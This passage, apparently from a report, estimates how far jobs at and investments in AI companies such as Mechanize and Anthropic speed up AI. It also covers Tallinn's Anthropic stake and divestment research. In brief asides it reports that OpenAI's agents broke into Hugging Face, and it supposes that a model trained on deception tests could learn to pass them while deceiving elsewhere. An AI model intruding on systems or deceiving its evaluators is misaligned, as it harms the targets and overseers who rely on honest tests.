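A coding tool used by frontier developers has a much larger effect per dollar of revenue. Suppose a start-up sells such a tool to 500 of their engineers for $2,000 a year each, earning $1 million a year. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year and the tool makes each one 2% more productive, the developers gain $5 million worth of labour. They would have spent the $1 million on something else useful, so the net gain is about $4 million, or nearly a minute and a half of acceleration. The same revenue from law firms would give about two seconds, using the shares from the worked example.

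The effect is smaller than a minute and a half if the engineers would otherwise have used a competing tool. If that tool cost the same and would have made them 1.5% more productive, the start-up's tool adds only half a percentage point, which is worth $1.25 million of labour and about 27 seconds.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that tools like this can have a real effect on AI timelines. They add that automating research in one field may help to automate it in another, so a tool for chemists could also speed up AI research. They don't offer the same reassurance about these tools as they do about negotiation software. One has to weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI arrived later. They also think that as AI applications come to do more of the important work, the world will lose more by going without them.

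If delaying dangerous AI by a year cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, a tool that brings it forward by a day adds about 0.003 percentage points of risk, or one chance in 36,500. By this rough estimate, and leaving aside its ordinary benefits, the tool is worth building if it reduces the risk by more than that in some other way. Most coding tools don't reduce the risk at all, so their makers would have to justify them by their ordinary benefits.

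### Training environments and Mechanize

Some start-ups sell directly to the people who train models. Mechanize, a San Francisco company, builds training environments, which are simulations of real work. A developer puts its model into an environment that contains, for example, a program with a bug. The model tries to fix the bug, and a grader scores the result. The developer uses the scores as rewards in training, so the model gets better at this kind of task. Mechanize says it sells environments to the leading AI labs and doesn't train models itself. It told job applicants that a single engineer takes each task from the first idea to the finished grader and works out what makes the task hard for the best current models.

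Mechanize's engineers do capabilities work even though they don't work at a frontier developer. An engineer who turns down OpenAI to avoid speeding up AI has the same reason to turn down Mechanize.

The effect is hard to measure, but Mechanize's valuation gives a starting point. Infobae reports that early in 2026 the company announced a $9.1 million funding round that valued it at $500 million. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that by August Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion for the company's people and technology, when it had about 35 staff. On 12 September, Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported that Google had completed the hiring deal and that co-founder Tamay Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August.

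If $1.5 billion measured what Mechanize added to AI development, the rule would give about nine hours, or 15 minutes for each member of staff. Those 15 minutes are several hundred times the legal software engineer's one second. This estimate is probably too high, though. Google wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding, so part of the price may be for customers it hopes to win from them, and catching up doesn't move the frontier. Google could also have spent the money on other AI work. Mechanize wasn't the only supplier, either. In July 2026, Mercor bought the start-up Deeptune to build its own training environments (Riley 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

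There are also reasons to think nine hours is too low. Mechanize was already selling to several developers, and the non-exclusive licence Google was discussing would let others keep using the technology. If developers have plenty of chips but too few good tasks to train on, a good environment is worth far more to them than it costs.

### The dispute over Mechanize

Mechanize attracted attention mainly because of who founded it. Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Ege Erdil had worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI and whose figures many safety researchers use. In April 2025 they announced that they would help automate the whole economy as soon as possible. They valued the market at $60 trillion a year, the total earnings of the world's workers. The reaction was fierce enough that a business magazine covered it (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*).

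Mowshowitz collected the responses in *You Better Mechanize*. The physicist Anthony Aguirre said he had great respect for the founders' work at Epoch and was sad to see them join the race. He expected full automation to be a huge loss for most people and to contribute directly to AI running out of control. The safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the founders had no plan for gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence as AI takes over their work. Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, thought this was part of a pattern. He said people in the safety community are good at spotting what gives power over AI, and then somebody grabs it. He found it jarring that people who had built tests of AI as a public good were now using that experience to speed AI up.

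It is less clear whether the founders had betrayed anyone. Besiroglu told Ngo that they had never been part of the safety community, and Ngo conceded that they were a less central example than he'd first thought. Tao Lin, another critic, had talked with all three over several years and said he didn't feel betrayed, because they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster AI. Betrayal matters to Epoch's funders, but it doesn't affect how much Mechanize speeds up AI.

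Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI, partly defended Mechanize. He wanted more effort to go into specialised AI and less into general superintelligence, and he saw Mechanize as a step in the right direction. Ngo replied that it was one of the least specialised products he had ever heard a company pitch. In its announcement, Mechanize promised to teach models to finish long tasks without clear criteria for success, to coordinate with others and to change their priorities when something went wrong. Ngo expected such autonomy to be the last part of general intelligence that developers would achieve, and Mechanize was working directly on it. On this point Ngo seems clearly right. The company has started with software engineering, but that is also the work most useful for building better AI.

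In 2023 Mowshowitz worried about the money that applications bring in, but he later focused instead on which capabilities a company was advancing. On this view, the legal software engineer has little to worry about and the Mechanize engineer has a great deal, as the estimates also suggest.

He thought the founders' decision made sense given what they believed. They didn't expect an AI that could do everything a remote worker does until 2040 to 2045. They thought most progress had come from computing power, which had grown ten-billionfold in ten years and could grow perhaps another thousandfold before the pace had to slow. They also expected the safety problems to be fairly easy. Automating ordinary jobs now mostly brings ordinary benefits if superintelligence is that far off, but it leaves less time to prepare if superintelligence is close. Events since then have made the shorter timeline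 look more likely. The founders said that AI would probably learn to act reliably on its own in three to five years, but little more than a year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The founders gave a more general defence in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They cite inventions that two people made independently, such as the modern aluminium smelting process, which Charles Hall and Paul Héroult both discovered in 1886. They say societies can give up nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, but didn't give up nuclear weapons because those have no substitute. In their view, an AI that replaces workers will always beat one that merely assists them, so someone will build it. They also think everyone should welcome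 full automation, because it could bring medical cures that extend billions of lives.

Even if all of this is true, joining Mechanize could still have an effect, since the founders agree that people can delay a technology. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which would be pointless if the date were fixed. They also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, but OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That two-year gap is long compared with any of the previous section's estimates, and people's choices presumably affected its length.

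In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, attacks the essay. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used wheels for transport, so a society can know of a useful technology and leave it alone. Renewable energy became competitive because governments and investors supported it for years before it was. Drago wants the same support for AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them, and he thinks it has to come soon, while ordinary people still have the money to buy such AI. He also argues that AI is short of talent, citing the billion dollars Meta offered a single researcher, who turned it down, and the half a billion it reportedly had to add. He argues that Mechanize calls its goal inevitable because it needs recruits.

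The Meta offer shows that a handful of researchers are extremely hard to replace. It is weak evidence about a good software engineer, whose refusal would leave Mechanize with a slightly worse hire. Drago also claims that the choices of a few companies have brought general intelligence decades closer, because experts now expect it much sooner than they did in 2020. But experts can change their forecasts even if the true date hasn't moved. Drago also has a stake in the argument, since he too is recruiting people to a view of the future that he has built a company on. Still, he's right that even if an outcome is inevitable in the long run, people should consider what happens in the meantime.

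### Tools meant to reduce risk

Drago's proposal belongs to a wider family of ideas about choosing which applications come first. In the main report, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, argue that some applications would help humanity to survive the arrival of advanced AI, and that people who worry about AI should be building them. They name three classes:

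- **Epistemic applications** help people to see what is coming and judge what is true. Examples are forecasting systems, reliable fact-checkers and AI that helps with hard philosophical questions.
- **Coordination-enabling applications** help groups to reach agreements and keep them. An AI inspector could check that a rival country is obeying a treaty without learning its other secrets.
- **Risk-targeted applications** deal with particular dangers. They include automated safety research, better information security and systems that detect new pathogens.

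The main claim is that safety methods are more likely to keep up with the models if AI can do safety research before it can do capabilities research. Suppose either ability could come first by up to two years, with every gap in that range equally likely. Getting the safety tool three months sooner would then put it first in an extra 6% of cases. If coming first would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, those three months would cut it by about 0.06 points. If each year of delay in dangerous AI would also cut the risk by one point, the tool's benefit would be cancelled out if it brought dangerous AI forward by about three weeks.

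That is far more acceleration than any ordinary start-up could cause, so a start-up building a useful safety tool can pay substantial model fees and still do more good than harm. But the result assumes that the tool works and arrives three months sooner than it otherwise would. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt discuss several ways this can fail. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, leaving little to speed up. A donor who funds a forecasting system may cause a company to drop its own, leaving the field where it would have been anyway. AI may soon make the work so easy that anyone could repeat it in an afternoon. Or a new generation of models may make the tool useless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

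They think that working on a product with obvious commercial value often makes it arrive a few weeks or months sooner at most, while work on a neglected product might make it arrive years sooner. They therefore recommend building tools that the market has little reason to build, and doing work that AI will be slow to take over, such as biological experiments. They also prefer good datasets to software designed around one model, because the data will still be useful when the model is obsolete.

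If the market would have supplied the same tool a month later, building it now does less good and also less harm, because AI developers would have received most of the fees a month later anyway. A tool that the market neglects has a lasting benefit, and it brings AI developers little revenue because few people will pay for it. The best projects by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's standard should therefore do the least to speed up AI through the fees they pay. They may also struggle as businesses. A start-up that has to satisfy investors will be tempted to turn its treaty-monitoring system into a product for corporate lawyers, which competitors would have built anyway.

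Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that around 30% of people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) should focus on these applications now, and that more than half could reasonably do so later. They give no calculation for the 30%. Part of their argument is that people can build useful tools in parallel, while political work has room for only a few people at the top. This is a reasonable argument for more work on applications but a weaker one for 30%, because companies already want better forecasts and faster negotiations and will pay for them. They also admit that better coordination might help a small group seize power, and that an AI that makes threats credible could be used for extortion.

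### Selling safety to developers

A company that sells safety tests to frontier developers has the same kind of customer as Mechanize and sometimes sells nearly the same product. Developers use Mechanize's tasks either to train their models or to measure what the models can do. A test with an automatic grader can serve either purpose, and the buyer decides how to use it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend building tests for useful skills because tests speed up progress by giving developers a target and letting models learn from their scores. In December 2024, Ngo noted that safety researchers were publishing tests of whether AI could automate AI research, which is close to what they would do if they wanted to bring about that automation.

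So the engineer should ask a safety-testing company what its customers may do with the tests. If the contract forbids training on them and the results go to a regulator or the public, the company mainly provides information, and a bad result might delay a release. If developers can train on the tests, the company's work is closer to Mechanize's. A model trained on a test for deception may also learn to pass the test while still deceiving people elsewhere.

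Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, raises a similar problem. A tool that shows why a model lies may also show why it fails at arithmetic, and developers will probably pay more readily for help with the arithmetic. Selling the tool could still be worthwhile. By the earlier break-even figure, a tool that saves developers $10 million worth of research a year brings AI forward by about three and a half minutes, which adds roughly a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction. A tool that helped to catch a deceptive model would easily make up for that. Whether a particular company's tool does so is a technical question that can't be settled by looking at sales, because developers may be buying the tool mostly for help with arithmetic.

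Anyone who joins such a company also has to consider that a frontier developer might hire its staff and license its technology, as Google did with Windsurf, Character AI and Mechanize. A safety start-up whose customers are all frontier developers is an obvious candidate for such a deal, and its promises about how it would use its tests may not hold afterwards. Founders can write restrictions into the licence, but they can't stop their employees from accepting a developer's offer.

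## Deciding whether to fund a private AI company

The legal software engineer's work provides a frontier developer with only a portion of her firm's fees, whereas an investor who buys new shares in a private developer gives it the full amount invested. A young developer has little to spend that money on except researchers and computing power, so the pass-through is close to one.

Early funding can also determine whether a company exists at all, which matters far more than the amount it adds to total spending. Anthropic's first funding round raised $124 million. At 2026 levels of spending, an extra $124 million brings AI forward by about 45 minutes. If total spending in 2021 was a tenth as large, the same sum would have brought AI forward by about seven and a half hours. But if Anthropic's research, and the pressure it put on its rivals, made the whole field 5% faster for five years, that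 would bring AI forward by three months. If there was a one-in-ten chance that Anthropic would never have got going without its first investors, they brought AI forward by about nine days in expectation, nearly thirty times the direct effect of their money.

The 5% and the one in ten are guesses. The second depends on what other investors would have done.

### Would someone else have paid?

An investment is additional to the extent that the company would otherwise have gone without the money. This depends on whether others would have invested, how soon, and on what terms.

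Suppose a start-up wants to raise $2 million and already has offers of $3 million. If an investor worried about AI safety puts in $50,000, somebody else puts in $50,000 less and the start-up raises the same amount. But the displaced investor still has $50,000, and if he specialises in AI, he'll probably put it into another AI start-up. The first investment then increases total AI funding. Total AI funding stays the same only if the displaced money goes outside AI.

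A delay in funding also matters. If Anthropic's first investors had refused and it had found the money six months later, the field would have gone without Anthropic's assumed 5% boost for that time, again losing about nine days of progress.

The terms of an investment are harder to quantify. One investor may want a board seat and a product within a year, while another asks for little and leaves the founders alone. The founders might use that freedom to hold back a dangerous model, or to spend years on research that a commercial backer would have stopped. So an investor can change what a company does even if someone else would have supplied the same amount of money.

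The best evidence that other investors want the shares is a competing offer in writing. A founder's word is weaker evidence, because founders who are selling shares like to suggest that demand is high, and a worried investor wants to believe them.

### Jaan Tallinn's bet

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype. In March 2009 he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could destroy humanity, and came away convinced. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he went on to invest more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups. He was an early backer of DeepMind and sat on its board before Google bought it in 2014. He described his philosophy as wanting to "displace money that doesn't care". CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports that he has also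 said he invests in AI companies simply to be around and talk to people.

Tallinn contacted Dario Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company. Before committing, he asked Amodei to look for offers from venture capital funds. According to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*, Tallinn wanted to take another investor's place without adding money that would speed up AI. He then led the $124 million Series A (the first large sale of shares to outside investors) for Amodei's company, Anthropic, which announced it in May 2021. MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021) lists the other investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Tallinn invested again in 2022, bringing his total to about $60 million.

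From the start, he thought it was great to have a developer focused on safety, but he also worried that "this is proliferation", since one more competitor might make everyone move faster. He turned down a board seat and suggested the AI safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser instead. In April 2026, he told the physicist and podcast host Steve Hsu that taking the seat would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation he co-founded.

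The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, but Anthropic and the other developers Tallinn had funded didn't sign it. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor. He still thought Anthropic was much more careful than its rivals, but he wasn't sure anyone should be building such models. He wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

His investments had given him access to the people in charge but very little control over them. He told Hsu that each shareholder's influence had shrunk as Anthropic grew, and that he had no direct part in the company's decision to hold back its Mythos model. He said he can't make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

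Tallinn also said that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, hoped for a while to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use that lead to make AI safer. This became impossible once OpenAI, and then Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), entered the field. So by Tallinn's account, Anthropic, the second developer he funded, helped ruin the strategy of DeepMind, the first. OpenAI had probably done most of the damage before Anthropic was founded in 2021, but a third serious competitor can't have made it easier for anyone to stop.

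### His later defence

Tallinn has since defended his policy, which is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He said he was open to improving it, but that any improvement had to allow for three things. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so in most alternative histories venture capital pays for Anthropic from the start, as it did for several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. The amount he gives away rises with his wealth. And his giving is needed most if AI moves fast, which is also when AI shares should do well. (Investing on that basis is called mission hedging, and it applies to listed shares as well.)

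The first claim is open to question. According to Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table*, venture firms passed on Anthropic for years because they thought its unusual structure and emphasis on safety over sales made it a bad investment. Tallinn maintains that the founders could easily have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a higher valuation, but didn't want venture capital's profit motive to shape their early strategy.

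Both accounts could be true, since some funds may have been willing to invest, but only on terms the founders disliked. Newcomer reports that Anthropic aimed to keep every venture firm's stake below 2% so that no single investor had too much control. If Anthropic could have raised the money on worse terms, Tallinn and Moskovitz mainly gave it independence, which may have slowed it down at first. Tallinn says Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited to deal with safety concerns. A company answerable to venture funds might have released it and started the chatbot boom before OpenAI did.

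His claim looks weaker for 2022. Anthropic raised $580 million that year, mostly from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then a leading donor to effective altruist causes. If venture firms were still turning Anthropic down, it would have struggled to replace that much money quickly. Google had invested $300 million by early 2023, so a refusal in 2022 might have delayed Anthropic by about a year or left Google owning more of it.

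Even if Tallinn is right that the money was replaceable, he has to show that his giving does more good than the investment did harm. He acknowledges that it is uncertain whether such efforts help or hurt overall. A safety team inside a company may not make up for the competition the company creates.

### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, also had the chance to invest in Anthropic. He declined, mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and its views on safety, or to take part in something he thought increased the risk of human extinction. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

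These reasons hold even if someone else would have bought the shares. An investor who takes a venture fund's place is still listed as a backer and still gets richer when the company does well. This makes Dai's position much stronger than an argument about acceleration, but it also makes the value of his refusal hard to estimate. His approval would have mattered mostly to people who knew his work, though some of them were engineers Anthropic wanted to hire.

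Tallinn agreed that signalling approval was a serious concern. It had made him hesitate, and he had discussed it with Yudkowsky around the time he invested. But it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined. He also called the criticism fair if one judges policies instead of single acts. Judging policies gives a separate reason to refuse, even when one's own effect is small.

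The refusal was expensive in hindsight. At Anthropic's IPO price in November 2026, Tallinn's stake was worth about 260 times what he had paid. With the same return, $100,000 would have become $26 million, which Dai could have given away. But nobody could have counted on this in 2021. Tallinn himself didn't expect to make a profit, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*.

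Other critics think the safety community made the mistake collectively. One argued to Tallinn that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up if he and Moskovitz had refused to fund it, and a much harder time if the wider safety community had treated it as another dangerous developer. The company might then have lost much of its support, including potential recruits. The same critic admitted that opposing Anthropic would have alienated its founders and lost the community both its influence over the company and the profits, but thought the community should still have coordinated to keep another developer from starting up.

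Tallinn replied that the founders would certainly have found the money. He conceded only that having investors known to care about safety may have helped with early recruiting, but he wasn't sure. The critic then accepted that venture funds would probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars anyway.

I̶f that is right, a boycott by investors alone would have achieved little, and the case for one rests on talent.

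Money from another fund would have been as useful to Anthropic as Tallinn's, but few people could do the research that its first employees did, and many of those few cared what the safety community thought. A boycott that deterred a handful of them could have delayed Anthropic more than the loss of $60 million. It would also have left the company with a less cautious staff.

### What the listing changed

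Before Anthropic went public, Tallinn conceded that his policy of "invest and redistribute" wouldn't work well if dangerous AI arrived very soon, because he couldn't easily sell his shares. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes part of his giving, granted $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. He said that about half of his philanthropy wasn't included in such figures, which suggests a total of around $80 million in 2024, a tiny fraction of what his stake was later worth.

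CzechCrunch values Tallinn's stake in Anthropic at $15.6 billion, based on the offer price of $83 a share in the company's November 2026 listing. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed the first day at just over $97. Five days after the listing, however, they traded below $83.

Tallinn still can't spend most of this money. Holders of more than 0.5% of Anthropic have to wait up to 365 days before selling, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Tallinn owns about 1.15%, so he may have to wait until November 2027. If the swarm of AI agents that Amodei warned of in September 2026 comes as early as Amodei feared, the money could arrive too late.

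If the money arrives in time, the bet looks good even on unfavourable assumptions. If Tallinn is blamed for all nine days of acceleration, including the other investors' share, and a year's delay cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, then he added 0.025 points of risk. Giving away his $15.6 billion stake would make up for this if it cut the risk by more than 0.025 points, a rate of one point per $624 billion. Tallinn told Hsu that the world spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, so his stake could pay for more than fifteen years of work at that level.

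Money on this scale may be hard to spend well, though, and additionality applies to donations too. Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold about 240 million shares and have promised to give away most of their wealth (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). At the offer price, their shares are together worth about $139 billion. If a tenth of that goes to AI safety, it will nearly match Tallinn's entire stake, and his donations will make less difference than they would have alone.

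Tallinn might still fund things that the founders won't. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reports that in December 2026 he called for a moratorium on training further models, which would presumably reduce the value of his shares. Dai's worry about bias evidently applies to some people more than others.

Moskovitz dealt with the conflict of interest differently. He and his wife moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't benefit personally. But Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a writer's claim that Anthropic's success helps to fund METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, through foundations linked to Moskovitz. Protos hadn't checked the claim, and METR says it takes no money from AI developers. Even so, a charity that has been given shares has a reason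 to want their price to rise.

For new investors, the listing removed the strongest argument against buying Anthropic's shares, which was that their money might decide whether the company survived. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from the offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, so a $60 million investment would have been less than 0.1% of that. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, so it will probably need more money from large investors. A small investor can now have that kind of influence only over a much younger company.

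### A grant that bought a board seat

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit, so the grant came with no shares and could never produce profits to spend on safety. Open Philanthropy wanted influence, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to help oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the extra money.

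The $30 million grant was nearly a quarter of the donations OpenAI received, which it later disclosed were only about $130 million in total. The grant looked unimportant in 2017 because OpenAI's backers had announced pledges of $1 billion, of which it would be 3%. Since donations fell far short of those pledges, the grant is much more likely than it seemed then to have given OpenAI money it would not otherwise have had.

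The blogger Benjamin Hoffman objected within weeks of the announcement. He argued that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have wanted something else in return for the seat, most likely Open Philanthropy's endorsement. This is a problem for anyone who tries to buy influence over a company that can get the money elsewhere. The company has no reason to give up control for the money alone, so the funder is probably also providing something harder to replace, such as its good name.

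Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. She later said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Toner then lost her seat.

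Critics of the grant say it gave money and respectability to a company that went on to lead the AI race. In the grant's defence, the board did have the formal power to remove the chief executive, far more than Tallinn's shares ever gave him, and few people in 2017 could have predicted that the staff would overturn such a decision. Still, the grant mostly failed to buy oversight. Tallinn's shares didn't give him much oversight either, but they may pay for other safety work.

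### Questions for a small investor

Someone with $25,000 to put into an AI start-up should be able to answer these questions before committing.

1. **What does the company sell, and to whom?** If all $25,000 is additional and counts as ordinary AI spending, it brings AI forward by about half a second. A company like Mechanize is another matter. If its $9.1 million round deserved all the credit for the high estimate of nine hours, a $25,000 share of it would be worth about a minute and a half.

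2. **Is the round already full?** If it is, the money mostly displaces another investor's. If the company will close without it, the investor should count the company's whole effect, multiplied by the chance that this cheque saves it. Buying shares from an early employee who wants to sell avoids giving the company any cash.

3. **Where would the displaced money go?** A fund that invests only in AI will find another AI company.

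4. **What are you contributing besides money?** A respected safety researcher's name may help a start-up to hire people who would otherwise have stayed away, and that could easily matter more than $25,000. Investing quietly reduces this effect, but it does nothing about bias.

5. **When could you sell?** Tallinn waited five and a half years for Anthropic to list and may have to wait another year to sell. Most start-ups never list at all. An investor who expects dangerous AI within five years shouldn't count on the profits to help prevent it.

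6. **What will you do with any profit?** Tallinn's defence is available only to people who give the money away. An investor who intends to do so should decide now how much and to whom, and tell someone who will ask about it later.

7. **What would make you criticise the company in public?** One of Tallinn's critics suggested that he publish his concerns about a start-up before investing in it, so that potential recruits could read them and hold the executives to account. A small investor can do the same. If the founders would refuse the money because of it, they expect silence as part of the deal.

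## Deciding whether to hold shares in listed AI companies

Unlike Tallinn, the saver with a pension in an index fund is mostly buying existing shares. These purchases speed up AI only if they raise a company's share price and the higher price leads the company to spend more on AI.

### From a share price to a data centre

If the fund puts $1,000 of his savings into Alphabet, Google's parent company, it has to bid the price up very slightly to find enough sellers. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2023) reviews the research on how large this effect is. The latest estimates imply that buying 1% of a company's shares raises their price by about 1%. On that basis, a $1,000 purchase adds about $1,000 to the total value of Alphabet's shares.

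Alphabet can't spend that $1,000, which belongs to its shareholders. A higher share price brings the company more cash only when it sells new shares. On 1 June 2026 it announced that it would raise $80 billion by selling shares, according to CNA's *Alphabet plans to raise $80 billion for AI goals, Berkshire to invest $10 billion* (2026). If the company is worth $4 trillion, $80 billion is 2% of its value, so an extra $1,000 of market value brings in $20 more for the same number of new shares.

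Alphabet may not even receive the $20. It set its target in dollars, so it could respond to a higher share price by selling fewer shares and still raise $80 billion. Existing shareholders would then keep a slightly larger part of the company, and AI spending wouldn't change. But two days later the sale had grown to $85 billion, as Dina reported in *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure* (2026). Evidently, a company can decide to raise more when demand is strong. If Alphabet takes the $20 and spends half of it on AI, the pass-through is 1%.

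In 2025, investors who pushed up the share prices of Google and Meta may even have left the companies with slightly less to spend on AI. Both were buying back their own shares, and a company that wants to buy back a fixed number of shares pays more when the price is higher.

Alphabet planned to sell half of the $80 billion gradually on the stock exchange, starting in the third quarter of 2026. A saver who buys an Alphabet share during that period may unknowingly be buying a new one from the company. His purchase makes little difference, because Alphabet would otherwise have sold the share to someone else at almost the same price. About $30 billion of the proceeds will go to taxes due when employees receive their share awards, according to Verdict's *Alphabet plans $80bn equity raise as Berkshire invests $10bn* (2026).

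A higher share price also makes acquisitions cheaper. A company buying a start-up for $10 billion in shares hands over about 1% fewer shares if its share price is 1% higher. If it would have bought the start-up anyway, the saving goes to its shareholders. AI progress speeds up only if the higher share price makes the deal possible and the start-up's staff then achieve more than they would have on their own.

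Paying staff in shares works in much the same way. An engineer who is due $300,000 in shares gets fewer after the price rises, which again mostly benefits the other shareholders. The shares she already owns become more valuable, which could persuade her to stay or make her rich enough to leave.

### What finance research finds

Most research on avoiding shares concerns companies that investors consider dirty or otherwise harmful. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, conclude that avoiding them achieves very little. When some investors refuse a company's shares, others have to hold more of them than they would like, and they want a higher expected return for doing so. That return is the company's cost of capital. If it rises, fewer of the company's projects are worth funding. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate the rise as roughly

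6% × s × g/(1 − g) × (1 − r²)

Here s is the targeted companies' share of the stock market, g is the fraction of investors' wealth that avoids them, and r is the correlation between their returns and those of the other companies. The 6% is the extra return that shares have historically earned over safe assets. The correlation matters because if two groups of shares rise and fall together, an investor can swap one for the other with little added risk, and so needs little extra return to do so.

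Berk and van Binsbergen put s at 27%, g at 2% and r at 0.93, which gives a rise of 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Even the highest estimates of g, around 33%, give only 10.6 basis points. They calculate that more than 80% of the market's wealth would have to take part for the effect to be significant.

AI companies probably resemble the rest of the market less than a broad mix of dirty companies does. If they make up 30% of the market and their correlation with the rest of it is 0.8, a boycott by 2% of investors raises their cost of capital by 1.3 basis points. If a rise of one percentage point would cut AI spending by 10%, which is a guess, the boycott would cut the $730 billion planned for 2026 by a little under $1 billion. In a $50 trillion stock market, roughly the size of the American one in 2021, the boycotters would be avoiding $300 billion of AI shares. Each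 dollar they withhold would then cut AI spending by about a third of a cent a year, or 0.3%, which is lower than the 1% from the Alphabet example but not wildly different.

Berk and van Binsbergen also tested their model on companies that joined or left an index for socially responsible investors between 2002 and 2021. Joining raised a share's price by 0.24%, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. We can't infer from this how far each dollar moves a price, because the funds were too small to have much effect. All the social index funds together held only about $200 billion, or 0.4% of the market. If buying 1% of a company raises its price by 1%, the price would rise by only 0.4% even if every one of those funds bought in.

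Gabaix and Koijen think that moving money into shares raises the stock market as a whole much more than standard theory predicts. They used quarterly data from 1993 to 2018 to isolate the changes in large investors' holdings that weren't part of a general trend, and looked at what happened to prices. They found that moving $1 from bonds to shares raises the value of the whole market by about $5, roughly a hundred times what most models predict. They attribute this to many funds having little freedom to react to prices. A fund that has to keep 80% of its money in shares can't sell most of them when they become expensive, and hedge funds, which could, own less than 5% of the market.

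Other studies they cite find a similar multiplier of about five for broad groups of shares, such as those of small companies. AI companies are such a group, so avoiding all of them may move prices more per dollar than avoiding only Alphabet. A multiplier of five would make the pass-through in the Alphabet example 5%, still a tenth of the 50% that some people assume when they argue about AI shares.

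Avoiding shares might also backfire. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) found that when raising money became more expensive, dirty companies polluted more per unit of output, while clean ones barely changed. They sorted companies into five groups by greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output. On average, companies in the dirtiest group emitted 261 times as much as those in the cleanest. The result held for all three of their ways of isolating changes in the cost of capital, one of which compared companies deep in debt with others when their industry did better or worse. A likely reason is that cleaner production costs money now and pays off later, whereas a company short of money wants cash soon.

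The main result doesn't carry over to AI. Hartzmark and Shue accept that making capital more expensive works for investors who simply want dirty companies to produce less, and people who want AI to slow down want the same thing from developers. But a developer's safety research also costs money now and brings benefits later, if at all. A developer under financial pressure might cut that research first and release its models sooner, though Hartzmark and Shue have no data on this.

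Berk advises people who dislike a company to buy its shares and vote. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, he points out that replacing a company's management often takes less than a majority. This is harder with the largest AI companies, because a tenth of a $4 trillion company costs $400 billion and the founders of Google and Meta hold shares with extra votes. Savers usually don't vote at all, because their fund managers vote for them.

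### Mowshowitz's exception for rich companies

In 2023, Mowshowitz advised worried people not to invest in an AI company that could plausibly be short of funds, since investment gives it more money and ambition. He made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft because he thought they had essentially unlimited cash, so their share prices had little or no effect on what they could spend. He left out Facebook, apparently because he loathes it.

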